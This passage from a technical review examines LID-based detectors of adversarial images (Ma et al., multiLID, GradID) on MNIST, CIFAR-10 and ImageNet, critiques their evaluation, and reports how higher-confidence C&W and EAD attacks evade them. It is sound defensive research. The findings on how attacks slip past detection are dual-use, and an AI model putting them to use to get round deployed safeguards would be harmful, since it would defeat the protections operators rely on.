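They tried values of k from 10 to just under 100 and kept the one with the highest average AUC over the five attacks, which was 20 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 30 on SVHN. They tuned k, like the kernel density bandwidth, on examples of the attacks to be detected.

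### Scoring a new input

To test a new input, the defender needs the network, the learned weights and a minibatch of normal training images, or just the activations of those images at every layer. The defender runs the input through the network once, computes 100 distances at each layer, turns the 20 smallest into an LID estimate and passes the list of estimates to the logistic regression.

Storing the activations takes a moderate amount of memory. In the CIFAR-10 network from the code Ma published for the paper, one image produces about 370,000 activations across all layers, so the activations for 100 images take up about 150 MB. Most of these activations come from the early convolutional layers.

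Ma and colleagues don't specify whether to reuse one minibatch or draw a new one for each input. Reusing one takes less computation, but any peculiarity of those 100 images then affects every score. With fresh minibatches, the detector can flag an input on one run but not on another.

### Which layers carry the signal

In the CIFAR-10 network, layer 0 is the input, layers 1 to 17 are convolution and pooling, layers 18 to 24 are fully connected layers with dropout, and layer 25 is the softmax. Ma and colleagues measured how well each layer's LID alone detects the C&W attack. The AUC rose above 50% only at the fully connected layers, and the separation was clearest at the softmax. They still feed all 26 estimates to the detector because they expect adversarial regions at every layer.

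The strong signal at the softmax may have a simple explanation that doesn't involve a high-dimensional region. Suppose a minibatch holds ten images of each class and the network is confident about all of them. Outputs might then be about 0.001 apart within a class and about 1.41 apart between classes. A normal image has nine neighbours from its own class and eleven from other classes, which gives an estimated LID of 0.3.

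A C&W example at κ = 0 lies just past the decision boundary, so its probability is split almost evenly between two classes. Its output is about 0.71 from the outputs of images in those two classes and 1.22 from those of all other images. It therefore has no close neighbours, and its estimated LID is at least 1.9. The estimate is far higher if all 20 neighbours come from the two classes.

Real outputs are less tidy than this, especially for a network with 85% accuracy, but the example shows that the softmax LID can work as a test of closeness to a decision boundary. If the detector's signal comes from that closeness, it should weaken when the attacker requires higher confidence. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (2018) did find that the LID detector's AUC tends to drop as the attack's confidence parameter κ increases.

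### How local the estimate is

The detector's 20 neighbours are a fifth of its minibatch, but they would be only 0.04% of the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

The radii differ less than these shares suggest. If the power law held throughout with an LID of 10, cutting the sample from 50,000 images to 100 would make the neighbourhood only 1.9 times as wide. The larger problem is that the power law is unlikely to hold, because at least half of even a normal image's neighbours usually come from other classes. In the later layers, where the classes form separate clusters, the estimate mostly reflects the size of the image's own cluster relative to the distance to the next one, which may be useful for detection but is not a local dimension.

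Ma and colleagues also tried a minibatch of 1,000 against the C&W attack, and the best AUC was higher than with 100 on all three datasets. They varied k from 10% to 90% of the minibatch, so even the smallest neighbourhood covered a tenth of the sample. The larger minibatch probably helped because an estimate from more neighbours has less random error. The experiment doesn't show whether a more local estimate would detect attacks better. A minibatch of 1,000 also requires ten times as many distance calculations.

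### The clean original in the minibatch

In these experiments, the minibatch used to score an adversarial image contains the clean image it was made from, which a real defender would not have. The published algorithm does not remove this image, and its presence could make the attack easier to detect. In pixel space on CIFAR-10, a C&W example is typically about 30 times closer to its original than to other images. That one neighbour would reduce an estimated LID of 20 to about 4.5. Noisy copies would also have their originals in the minibatch, but normal images would have no such close neighbour.

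Ma's code partly avoids the problem by sorting the distances from an image to those in the minibatch and always discarding the smallest. This removes a normal image itself, at distance zero, and in the early layers it almost always removes the clean original of an adversarial image. The adversarial image's remaining neighbours are nearly the same as those of the original, which is consistent with the lack of any signal in those layers.

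In the later layers, the attack may have moved the features so far that the original image is no longer the nearest neighbour. The code then discards a genuine neighbour and uses neighbours 2 to 21, whereas for a normal image it uses neighbours 1 to 20. This raises the estimate even if the geometry is the same. Under the power law with dimension m, the sum in the estimator's denominator averages 19/m for neighbours 1 to 20 and 16.4/m for neighbours 2 to 21, so the estimated LID is about 16% too high. In a single layer, this bias alone would give an AUC of about 67% between two groups of images with identical true LIDs.

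The noisy control might not reveal this error. The network responds weakly to random noise, so a noisy copy usually stays close to its original, and the code discards the right image. The inflation would then mainly affect the adversarial examples, which should have a higher LID according to the theory.

This alone can't explain AUCs close to 99%, although a logistic regression could combine small biases from several layers. Ma and colleagues built the test minibatches in the same way as the training minibatches, and they report no results with the originals removed. The code has also changed since the paper. According to a note from September 2018, batch normalisation, which rescales activations, was added to the networks. The version used for the published figures may have differed in other ways too.

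The code's rule causes a different problem when the detector is used. If a defender discards the nearest neighbour of every new input, normal inputs also lose a genuine neighbour, and their estimates are about 16% higher than those the logistic regression was trained on. This could cause false alarms. Discarding nothing is better, but adversarial inputs then lose the artificial increase they had in the experiments. Rerunning the code with reference images that exclude the originals, and without discarding any neighbour of an altered image, would show how much this increase matters.

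### Training on one attack and meeting another

Ma and colleagues also trained the detector on FGSM alone and tested it on the other attacks, using CIFAR-10. Compared with training and testing on the same attack, the AUC fell from 82.51% to 82.30% for BIM-a, from 99.78% to 91.61% for BIM-b, from 95.87% to 89.93% for JSMA and from 98.94% to 93.32% for C&W. They took these results as a sign that the regions reached by different attacks have similar dimensional properties.

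The result did not carry over to larger networks. *Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection* (Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper, 2022) repeated this kind of test with six attacks, including DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary by treating the network as roughly linear, and AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks with no parameters to tune. On a wide residual network (a ResNet with more channels per layer) trained on CIFAR-10, an LID detector trained on FGSM had an AUC of 50% against every other attack. On ImageNet, the AUC was 73% to 78% against BIM, PGD and AutoAttack but only about 50% against DeepFool and C&W.

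On ImageNet, detectors trained on DeepFool or C&W had AUCs between 0.0% and 1.2% against BIM, PGD and AutoAttack, so they rated nearly every adversarial example as less suspicious than nearly every normal image. BIM-b causes a similar reversal in dropout uncertainty. The two groups of attacks shifted the LID scores in opposite directions, at least in the combination of layers that these detectors relied on.

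Training an LID detector on a wider range of examples can make it worse. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* describes detectors each trained on one attack at five confidence levels combined, from κ = 0 to κ = 40. They did worse than detectors trained at a single level, despite having five times as many adversarial examples to train on. For every attack, they detected fewer than 45% of the adversarial examples and had AUCs below 85%. This may be because the same layer's LID rises at one confidence level and falls at another, a pattern that logistic regression fits poorly because it gives each layer only one weight.

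### multiLID: keeping the neighbours separate

The LID estimate reduces 20 distances to one number per layer. Lorenz and colleagues argue that this mixes information about close neighbours with information about distant ones, so their method, multiLID, keeps one number per neighbour. The i-th entry for an input x in a given layer is

multiLID(x)[i] = −ln(rᵢ / rₖ)

These are the terms that the LID estimator adds up, so the LID estimate is simply 1 divided by the average entry.

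Two inputs can have the same estimated LID but different entries. With four neighbours at distances 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, the entries are 0.69, 0.36, 0.11 and 0. With neighbours at 0.37, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.0, they are 0.99, 0.11, 0.05 and 0. The estimated LID is 3.5 in both cases, but the second input has one very close neighbour and three near the edge of the neighbourhood. A detector that receives the separate entries can distinguish the two inputs.

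As a result, with 13 layers and 20 neighbours, each image has 260 features instead of the 13 in the original method, although the last feature for each layer is always 0.

Lorenz and colleagues also took features from the last rectified linear layer in each block of the network, whereas an earlier implementation had used convolutional outputs. They replaced logistic regression with a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees and can learn rules that depend on several features at once. The table shows what the choice of layers and the separate entries contribute to AUC on CIFAR-10 with the wide residual network, using logistic regression throughout.

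| Features | FGSM | BIM | PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID, convolutional outputs | 90.3% | 77.8% | 73.8% | 81.2% |
| multiLID, convolutional outputs | 100.0% | 98.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| LID, rectified linear outputs | 99.8% | 95.7% | 93.0% | 98.8% |
| multiLID, rectified linear outputs | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Separating the neighbours makes the largest difference, but the choice of layers alone adds 9 to 19 points to plain LID. An LID result from one set of layers is therefore weak evidence of how the method would perform with another.

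With the random forest, multiLID had an AUC of 100.0% against all six attacks on five combinations of network and dataset. Plain LID did poorly on several of these. Against DeepFool and C&W, its AUCs were between 56% and 66% on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Logistic regression on the multiLID features had AUCs of at least 99.8%.

Perfect scores on all 30 tests are somewhat suspicious. Lorenz and colleagues follow the evaluation of Ma and colleagues, with minibatches of 100 and 20 neighbours. If their code also compares adversarial images with a minibatch that contains the originals and discards the nearest image, the resulting bias would affect multiLID more than LID. Using neighbours 2 to 21 lowers the first entry by about 27% on average, but the sum of all the entries by only 14%. This bias is probably too small to produce perfect detection, but it would make detection easier at every layer where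 it occurs.

Lorenz and colleagues trained a random forest on plain LID features from BIM examples on CIFAR-100 and tested it on DeepFool. Its AUC was 98.4%, compared with 60.7% for logistic regression trained on DeepFool itself, yet it classified only 51.6% of the images correctly. The forest must have scored almost all the DeepFool examples above the normal images but below the threshold for an alarm. That could happen if the same normal images appeared in both the training and the test data, because a forest can memorise normal images from its training data and give them scores close to zero, so anything new scores higher. Confirming this explanation would require checking how the data were split.

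The accuracy figures also suggest that the test sets contained no noisy copies, because detectors that performed at chance had accuracies of 50%, as they would with equal numbers of adversarial and normal images. If there were none, the perfect scores don't show that multiLID can ignore harmless noise.

Lorenz and colleagues report that the random forest reaches high accuracy with as few as three neighbours. An LID computed from three neighbours would be useless as an estimate of dimension because its theoretical variance is infinite, so it is hard to describe what multiLID detects in that case as the dimension of an adversarial region. The random forest also stayed accurate on weaker attacks, while logistic regression became less accurate as the perturbations became smaller.

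Transfer between attacks was mixed for multiLID as well. It worked well in both directions among BIM, PGD and AutoAttack, and between DeepFool and C&W, but failed for some pairs, such as FGSM and C&W on ImageNet. These groups match how the attacks operate, since BIM, PGD and AutoAttack take repeated gradient steps within a fixed limit, while DeepFool and C&W look for the smallest change that fools the classifier. Lorenz and colleagues tested each attack separately at fixed settings and write that "we do not claim to have solved the actual problem".

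*Detecting Images Generated by Deep Diffusion Models using their Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2023) uses the same multiLID features to recognise images made by diffusion models. It uses ten neighbours and eight layers, which gives 80 numbers per image. This suggests that the distances to neighbours reflect many kinds of systematic difference between two sets of images, including those caused by attacks.

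Researchers have also applied LID to speech and text. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) measures it layer by layer in two speech models, WavLM and wav2vec 2.0, and compares adversarial changes with benign ones at matched signal-to-noise ratios. *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) combines LID with curvature to detect adversarial prompts. It reports that the choice of representation and neighbourhood directly affects how well adversarial prompts can be distinguished from benign ones, much as the choice of layers did for Lorenz and colleagues.

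### GradID: dimension in the space of gradients

Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki (2025), in *GradID*, expect the opposite pattern, with natural data having the higher dimension. They measure dimension in a different space, using each image's gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters. This gradient shows how training on that image would change the network. To save computation, they use only the gradients for the last layer or last few layers.

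They reason that adversarial examples lie in narrow, steep parts of the loss surface, where a tiny change to the image changes the loss a great deal. They suppose that this forces the gradients of adversarial examples into a few related directions, while the gradients of natural images spread over more directions.

The first version of the detector judges groups of images. Razmjoo and colleagues simulated five clients, one with clean images and four with adversarial ones, that send gradients to a server. The server estimates the dimension of each client's gradients and flags a client if its estimate is too far from that of a trusted set. This method was more than 95% accurate on SVHN.

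The second version judges one image at a time. It adds the image's gradient to a reference set of gradients from natural images (50 in the SVHN test) and estimates the dimension of the enlarged set. The detector flags the image if this estimate falls below the 10th or above the 90th percentile of the values for clean images. The table gives the share of adversarial examples the detector caught on CIFAR-10 and COCO, a collection of larger photographs.

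| Dataset | FGSM | PGD | BIM | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.4% | 100.0% | 98.4% | 92.7% | 100.0% |
| COCO | 93.9% | 95.3% | 86.2% | 85.4% | 87.6% |

These figures look better than they are because the thresholds are set to reject 20% of clean images. The false alarm rate should therefore be around 20%, but the comparison with other detectors gives only detection rates.

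A more basic problem is that the gradient depends on the image's label, and Razmjoo and colleagues define the loss with the true label, which nobody knows for a new input when the detector is in use. A defender who knew the true label could detect every successful attack by comparing it with the network's prediction, without estimating dimension.

Using the true label also makes the gradients of natural and adversarial images differ greatly in size. In the last layer, the gradient is the product of two lists, the features and the errors (the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones). If there are two classes and the network gives 99% to the right one, the errors are (−0.01, 0.01). If an attack makes the network give 99% to the wrong class, the errors are (−0.99, 0.99), which is 99 times as large. A detector could pick up this difference in size even if the dimension of the gradients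 were the same. If the predicted label were used instead, a confident adversarial example would have a small gradient, like a confident natural image. Razmjoo and colleagues also concentrate on attackers who do not try to evade the detector.

Even if their hypothesis is right, it doesn't contradict the claim of Ma and colleagues, because the two papers measure different objects in different spaces. GradID's hypothesis compares the dimension of a set of adversarial gradients with that of a set of natural ones. Ma and colleagues use activations to measure how normal examples are spread around a single adversarial one. A group of adversarial examples could lie on a low-dimensional surface while each of them is still isolated from the normal data and so has a high LID. GradID's test on single images also doesn't depend on which kind of data has the higher dimension, since it flags both unusually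 high and unusually low values.

Razmjoo and colleagues describe their finding as the opposite of what happens in the input space. But Ma and colleagues found the rise on CIFAR-10 in the last layers, not at the input. The reversed AUCs on ImageNet challenge the idea that attacks raise LID more directly, because they come from the same kind of estimate on the same kind of features as the CIFAR-10 result.

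## The three detectors compared on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Ma and colleagues built their experiments on the detection framework that Feinman and colleagues had published a year earlier. The later paper nearly repeats the earlier one's tests of kernel density and Bayesian uncertainty, and adds LID, which the earlier paper did not include.

### The two set-ups

| | Feinman and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
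|---|---|---|
| MNIST network, accuracy | LeNet, an early convolutional design, 98.7% | 5-layer convolutional network, 99.29% |
| CIFAR-10 network, accuracy | 12-layer convolutional network, 82.6% | 12-layer convolutional network, 84.56% |
| Images used to train the detector | the classifier's own training images | 80% of the correctly classified test images |
| Attacks used to train the detector | all of them together | one at a time, the same as in the test |
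| Form of the C&W attack | L0 | L2 |

Both groups attacked only images that the network classified correctly, and both counted normal and noisy images as negatives. The second paper's test split had about 2,000 images of each kind for MNIST and 1,700 for CIFAR-10.

Feinman and colleagues trained their detector on images that the network had already learned from, and a network tends to be more certain about such images. They also don't mention removing each image from its own density estimate, so the estimate may have included that image at distance zero. Normal images may therefore have had lower uncertainty and higher density during the detector's training than in the test, which could have distorted the weights that the logistic regression gave to the two scores.

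Ma and colleagues avoided this by training the detector on images the classifier had never seen. They also chose the bandwidth and the number of neighbours by cross-validation within the training part, so the test images did not influence these settings. They left the number of dropout runs at 50.

### Density and uncertainty combined

Feinman and colleagues plot separate ROC curves for density and uncertainty and report that the combined detector does better than either, but they give AUCs only for the combined detector.

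| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 90.57% | 72.23% |
| BIM-a | 97.23% | 81.05% |
| BIM-b | 82.06% | 95.41% |
| JSMA | 98.13% | 91.52% |
| C&W (L0 form) | 97.94% | 92.17% |
| All attacks together | 92.59% | 85.54% |

The figures in the last row are slightly below the averages of the five attacks (93.19% and 86.48%). One likely reason is that pooling compares the examples of one attack with the noisy copies made for another. For example, a detector then has to score a BIM-a digit with a small change as more suspicious than a digit with the much heavier noise that matches FGSM.

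### LID against the other two

The next table gives the AUCs from Ma and colleagues, who trained each detector separately for each attack. KD+BU is a logistic regression on the kernel density and Bayesian uncertainty scores.

| Dataset and attack | KD | BU | KD+BU | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 78.12% | 32.37% | 82.43% | 96.89% |
| MNIST, BIM-a | 98.14% | 91.55% | 99.20% | 99.60% |
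| MNIST, BIM-b | 98.61% | 25.46% | 98.81% | 99.83% |
| MNIST, JSMA | 68.77% | 88.74% | 90.12% | 92.24% |
| MNIST, C&W (L2 form) | 95.15% | 71.30% | 95.35% | 99.24% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 64.92% | 70.53% | 70.40% | 82.38% |
| CIFAR-10, BIM-a | 68.38% | 81.60% | 81.33% | 82.51% |
| CIFAR-10, BIM-b | 98.70% | 97.32% | 98.90% | 99.78% |
| CIFAR-10, JSMA | 85.77% | 87.36% | 88.91% | 95.87% |
| CIFAR-10, C&W (L2 form) | 91.35% | 91.39% | 93.77% | 98.94% |

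On CIFAR-10, where both groups used 12-layer networks, their results for the combined detector agree to within 3.5 points for every attack. On MNIST they differ by up to 17 points, with the largest gap for BIM-b, where Ma and colleagues report 98.81% and Feinman and colleagues 82.06%.

Training on one attack at a time probably explains much of that gap. Most attacks raise uncertainty, so a logistic regression fitted to all of them treats high uncertainty as a sign of an attack. This makes it worse at detecting BIM-b examples, whose uncertainty is often low. A regression fitted to BIM-b alone can ignore uncertainty or treat low uncertainty as the sign of an attack.

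FGSM is the hardest attack to detect on CIFAR-10. It takes one step of fixed size regardless of where the decision boundary is, so some images end up just past the boundary and others well beyond it. This makes low density and high uncertainty unreliable signs of an attack. LID does better, perhaps because it uses every layer. FGSM changes nearly all pixels by the same amount, and the early layers may respond differently to such a regular pattern than to Gaussian noise. This explanation is a guess, because Ma and colleagues show layer-by-layer results only for the C&W attack.

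BIM-a is easy to detect on MNIST and hard to detect on CIFAR-10, and its step size may explain why. In Ma's released code, one step moves an image by at most about 0.28 in L2 distance on either dataset. The mean change on MNIST was 2.30, which takes at least eight steps, so the attack stops soon after crossing the boundary. The mean change on CIFAR-10 was 0.48, or about two steps, so the last step can move the image past the boundary by a large fraction of the whole change.

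This would also explain why C&W is much easier to detect than BIM-a on CIFAR-10, although its mean change is smaller (0.37). At the default attack confidence, C&W stops almost exactly at the boundary, where uncertainty is high and the output has few close neighbours. The C&W attack in the code also targets a randomly chosen class, which may require a larger change in the features, whereas BIM-a moves to whichever wrong class it reaches first.

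BIM-b is the easiest attack to detect on CIFAR-10 for all four detectors. Its L2 changes were unusually large, averaging 3.39, compared with 2.14 in Feinman and colleagues' experiments. The limit of 0.05 per pixel value in Ma's code allows an L2 change of at most 2.77, so the limit for this attack in the paper's experiments must have been looser. Weaker versions of BIM-b might be harder to detect.

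**JSMA** produces LID's lowest AUC on MNIST and one of density's lowest, 68.77%. The density figure is surprising because Feinman and colleagues found that 98.5% of JSMA digits had a lower density than their originals. Comparing an image with its own original is an easier test, so the two figures are compatible, but they suggest that density could have done better here.

### Attacks that failed

In the second paper, the MNIST network still correctly classified 11.09% of the FGSM examples, between 10.00% and 10.43% of the BIM and JSMA examples, and 3.92% of the C&W examples. On CIFAR-10 the highest figure was 3.15%, for FGSM. Ma's code keeps these failed attempts and labels them as adversarial. If the published experiments did the same, the MNIST detection results include examples that did not fool the classifier.

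LID's AUC of 99.83% on BIM-b would then mean that it also flagged the failed attacks. Even if every successful example had scored above every negative, the failed ones would need an AUC of about 98% for the overall AUC to be that high. LID would be detecting traces of the attack whether or not the attack had worked. That may suit a defender who wants to know about every attempt, but it means rejecting images that the network classifies correctly.

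When the C&W attack never reaches its target class, the code returns a uniformly grey image, which the evaluation counts as an adversarial example. A grey image is almost 14 away from a typical digit in L2 distance, so a few could noticeably raise the average. The mean change of 4.21 on MNIST is about twice the 2.05 that Carlini and Wagner needed, although the difference in networks could also explain this. Some of the MNIST examples that LID detected so well may therefore have been blank. On CIFAR-10 nearly every C&W attack succeeded, so the 98.94% there doesn't have this problem.

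### How large is LID's lead?

LID has the highest AUC for every attack Ma and colleagues tested on all three datasets, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The margins vary a great deal, although they write that LID outperforms the other measures "by large margins" in all cases.

On CIFAR-10, LID leads KD+BU by 12 points on FGSM (82.38% against 70.40%), 7 on JSMA and 5 on C&W (98.94% against 93.77%). It leads by about one point on BIM-a (82.51% against 81.33%) and BIM-b (99.78% against 98.90%). On MNIST, it leads by 14 points on FGSM and by less than 4 on the other attacks. FGSM, the crudest of the five attacks, is the only one for which the lead exceeds ten points on any of the three datasets.

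A difference in points understates LID's advantage when both AUCs are close to 100%. On BIM-b, KD+BU falls short of a perfect AUC by 1.10 points and LID by 0.22, so LID makes a fifth as many ranking errors. On BIM-a for CIFAR-10, LID makes only 6% fewer errors than KD+BU, and uncertainty alone, at 81.60%, is slightly closer to LID than KD+BU is. With about 1,700 adversarial images in the test, a standard approximation gives an AUC near 82% a margin of error of roughly ±1.3 points, so this result is best counted as a tie.

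The comparison also favours LID in two ways that have little to do with dimension. On CIFAR-10, the LID detector combines scores from 26 layers, with weights fitted to the attack it will face, while density and uncertainty provide one score each. Ma and colleagues did not test density at every layer, so these results don't show how much of LID's lead comes from using more layers.

The other advantage is that the density baseline may have used a poor bandwidth. Ma's code contains disabled bandwidths, tuned separately for each class, which lie between 0.13 and 0.34 on MNIST and are all 0.10 on CIFAR-10. These are much smaller than the published values of 3.79 and 0.26. They may belong to a later version of the networks, whose activations could have a different scale, and the code doesn't record how well they worked. Still, a better-tuned density detector might have narrowed the gap.

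### The disagreement about uncertainty on MNIST

For FGSM on MNIST, the two papers seem to contradict each other. Feinman and colleagues found that uncertainty was higher for 92.2% of the adversarial digits than for their originals, and for 79.5% than for their noisy copies. But the uncertainty detector in the second paper had an AUC of 32.37%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

In both papers, BIM-a raises uncertainty most, followed by JSMA, C&W, FGSM and BIM-b. The papers report different levels, which might be due to several differences in set-up.

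The first paper compares each adversarial image with its own original, while AUC compares it with every negative. This can make a large difference, but not one as large as this. The AUC against normal images would be lowest, at 42.5%, if the 92.2% came from the least uncertain originals and were only slightly more uncertain than them, while the other 7.8% were less uncertain than every normal image. The same calculation gives 31.6% for noisy images, so the AUC against both together could not be lower than about 37%.

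About 11% of the FGSM examples in the second paper did not fool the network, and they may have had low uncertainty. Even if all of these failed attacks scored below every negative example, the AUC for the successful attacks would be only about 36%.

The second paper's MNIST network was more accurate and may have been more confident. FGSM's changes had almost the same average size in both papers (6.22 and 6.26), more than twice that of BIM-a's. On a confident network, such a large step could move many digits so far into the wrong class that dropout no longer affects the prediction, as happens with BIM-b. The low AUC for BIM-b on the same network (25.46%) fits this explanation.

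A detector trained and tested on the same attack shouldn't normally have an AUC below 50%, because the logistic regression can learn to treat low uncertainty as the warning sign, as it did for BIM-b on CIFAR-10. With a single input, however, the regression's direction depends on which group has the higher average, while AUC depends on how the images rank. A few very large values can make the two disagree, which puts the AUC below 50%.

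Suppose every negative has an uncertainty of 0.01, while seven of ten adversarial images have 0.001 and three have 0.2. The adversarial average is about 0.06, so the regression gives higher scores to images with higher uncertainty. But only three of the ten adversarial images score above the negatives, so the AUC is 30%. If the two groups' values are swapped, the regression gives higher scores to images with lower uncertainty. The AUC is again 30%, because 70% of the negatives are less uncertain than the adversarial images and therefore score higher.

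The second case would reconcile the papers, because using high uncertainty as the warning sign would give an AUC of 67.63%, which is compatible with the paired results of Feinman and colleagues. Some noisy digits would need to have very high uncertainty, which is plausible when the noise is as heavy as the FGSM changes. In the first case, the two networks must have responded differently to FGSM. The training and test parts might also have differed enough to reverse the direction, since Ma's code trains on the first 80% of the images in their original order.

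Neither paper gives enough information to decide which explanation is right. Ma and colleagues don't report the sign of the fitted weight or the distribution of the scores, and Feinman and colleagues give no AUC for uncertainty alone. In either case, reversing the detector's scores would raise its AUC to 67.63% on FGSM and 74.54% on BIM-b. Uncertainty is therefore a weaker signal than density for these two attacks on MNIST, and a weak one overall, but it is more useful than the published figures suggest.

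### Detectors trained only on FGSM

Ma and colleagues also trained all three detectors on FGSM examples from CIFAR-10 and tested them on the other four attacks. They did not include KD+BU in this test. The table compares the results with those for detectors trained and tested on the same attack.

| Test attack | KD, trained on FGSM | KD, same attack | BU, trained on FGSM | BU, same attack | LID, trained on FGSM | LID, same attack |
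|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM-a | 69.15% | 68.38% | 81.67% | 81.60% | 82.30% | 82.51% |
| BIM-b | 89.71% | 98.70% | 2.65% | 97.32% | 91.61% | 99.78% |
| JSMA | 85.72% | 85.77% | 86.79% | 87.36% | 89.93% | 95.87% |
| C&W | 91.22% | 91.35% | 91.27% | 91.39% | 93.32% | 98.94% |

LID has the highest AUC in every row, but its lead is smaller than before. Its lead over the better of the two single scores falls from 7.6 points to 2.1 on C&W and from 8.5 to 3.1 on JSMA. Most of LID's lead on these attacks therefore came from fitting the layer weights to the attack in advance.

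For density and uncertainty, the choice of training attack should hardly matter, because a logistic regression with one input can only preserve or reverse the ranking of the images. The AUC should therefore stay the same or become 100% minus its old value. The ranking is reversed for uncertainty on BIM-b, where 2.65% is almost exactly 100% minus 97.32%, so the score still separates the images as well as before.

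By the same reasoning, an uncertainty detector trained on BIM-b would flag low-uncertainty inputs as adversarial, so its AUC would be about 9% on C&W and about 13% on JSMA. Ma and colleagues tested only detectors trained on FGSM and left the other combinations to future work.

Density's drop in AUC on BIM-b, from 98.70% to 89.71%, is harder to explain, because changing the training attack cannot change the AUC if the scores are the same. The paper mentions scaling the test data to fit the training data. Scaling adversarial and ordinary images separately could change their ranking, but the released code scales them together. If density's true AUC on BIM-b is 98.70% in both experiments, a density detector trained on FGSM would beat LID's 91.61%, and LID would no longer lead on every attack.

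### One network and one run

Each paper reports results for one network per dataset and doesn't report how much they vary over repeated runs. Ma's code fixes the random seed, which helps others repeat a run but doesn't show how much the results would change with another seed.

The FGSM test gives a rough idea of this variation. Once the reversed score is flipped, density and uncertainty give eight pairs of AUCs that should be identical. Apart from density on BIM-b, the pairs differ by 0.03 to 0.77 points, perhaps because of new random noise or new dropout runs. LID's lead on BIM-a is about the same size as the largest of these differences. Retraining the network from a different starting point would probably cause more variation, and the two papers' MNIST results show how much AUCs can differ between networks and procedures. Carlini and Wagner failed to detect their attack with density on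 a CIFAR-10 ResNet, which is another reason not to generalise from a single network.

Ma and colleagues used default attack settings and say that their examples may not be the strongest. Their AUCs don't measure how the detectors respond when the attacker aims for higher-confidence misclassifications.

The AUC scores also don't establish how many attacks a detector would catch at a low false alarm rate. LID's AUC of 99.78% for BIM-b on CIFAR-10 means it must catch at least 78% of those attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%. Its AUC of 98.94% for C&W is too low to guarantee that it catches any at that rate. The real detection rates are probably much higher than these minimums, but neither paper reports them at a fixed false alarm rate.

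## LID under stronger attacks, and a general limit on detection

Ma and colleagues ran the C&W attack at its default confidence of κ = 0, which leaves an image just past the decision boundary. Within months, two other groups tested LID at higher confidence levels. As in the original paper's main experiments, the attackers did not know about the detector.

### High-confidence examples on CIFAR-10

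In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine methods accepted at one machine-learning conference, including the LID detector. They obtained a detector that Ma and colleagues had trained on C&W examples, and they trained a second one themselves on FGSM examples. They then made high-confidence adversarial examples from CIFAR-10 images without changing any pixel value by more than 0.015, or about 4 on the usual 0–255 scale.

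The classifier's accuracy fell to 2%, and LID classified 97% of the adversarial examples as benign, along with 98% of unaltered test images. The detector therefore caught 3% of the attacks at a false alarm rate of 2%, which is hardly better than flagging images at random. Athalye and colleagues give a single rate and do not say which of the two detectors it belongs to.

Athalye and colleagues' summary table gives a different figure for LID on CIFAR-10, an accuracy of 5% at an L∞ change of up to 0.031. Accuracy in that table is the share of attacked images that a defence still handles correctly, not a detection rate. They do not show how they arrived at 5%, but it may come from their detailed results. If the network classified 2% of the attacked images correctly and the detector flagged 3%, the two together stopped the attack on at most 5% of the images. A change of no more than 0.015 is also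 within the table's looser limit of 0.031, so the figure would hold there too.

Carlini and Wagner found in 2017 that many detectors other than LID miss adversarial examples even when the attacker does not know a detector is in use. Athalye and colleagues question whether high LID is a property of all adversarial examples or a by-product of certain attacks.

### Training the detector at the same confidence

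Neither detector had seen high-confidence C&W examples during training, so more suitable training data might have fixed the problem. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) tested this in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, using the networks and default settings that Ma and colleagues had released. They attacked 1,000 correctly classified images from each dataset at five confidence levels, and trained a separate detector for each attack and level. This favours the defender, who would not normally know which confidence level an attacker had chosen.

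They used the C&W attack and a generalisation of it called EAD (elastic-net attack). EAD also penalises the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute pixel changes. It can select its final example by L1 distance alone or by a combination of L1 and L2, and the table gives results for the combined rule. The first figure in each cell is the AUC, and the second is the share of adversarial examples that the detector flagged.

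| κ | MNIST, C&W | MNIST, EAD | CIFAR-10, C&W | CIFAR-10, EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.2% / 58.6% | 87.9% / 60.4% | 99.1% / 89.2% | 82.2% / 42.9% |
| 10 | 86.0% / 53.8% | 84.5% / 53.5% | 93.9% / 65.4% | 92.3% / 60.4% |
| 20 | 78.6% / 36.8% | 79.0% / 36.5% | 83.2% / 43.2% | 87.1% / 46.9% |
| 30 | 77.8% / 31.5% | 78.2% / 35.3% | 82.9% / 43.3% | 82.9% / 44.3% |
| 40 | 81.9% / 48.9% | 82.0% / 45.6% | 82.9% / 40.4% | 82.9% / 41.3% |

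The C&W result on CIFAR-10 at κ = 0 reproduces the 98.94% AUC that Ma and colleagues reported. The AUC falls by 16 points as κ rises to 20, then levels off. On MNIST, LID's AUC is 89.2% even at κ = 0, compared with 99.24% in the original paper. This may be because Lu and colleagues let the attack produce any wrong class, while Ma's code targets a randomly chosen wrong class and, when the attack fails, returns a grey image, which should be easy to detect.

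Detection can depend on EAD's selection rule as well as on confidence. At κ = 0 on CIFAR-10, the AUC for EAD is 82.2% with the combined rule but 93.9% when EAD selects by L1 distance alone. On MNIST, the choice of rule changes the AUC by about one percentage point. Lu and colleagues don't explain the gap on CIFAR-10, and they report only one run of each test.

Lu and colleagues give no false alarm rates, so the detection rates are harder to interpret than the AUCs. The detector flagged about 40% of C&W examples at κ = 40 on CIFAR-10, compared with 3% in the test by Athalye and colleagues. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the attacks differed, but training the detector at the right confidence level probably recovers some of the lost detection.

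### Why confidence can change an example's LID

In the simplified minibatch used earlier, the ten images of each class form a tight cluster. At the softmax layer, a C&W example at κ = 0 could lie far from every cluster and have a high LID.

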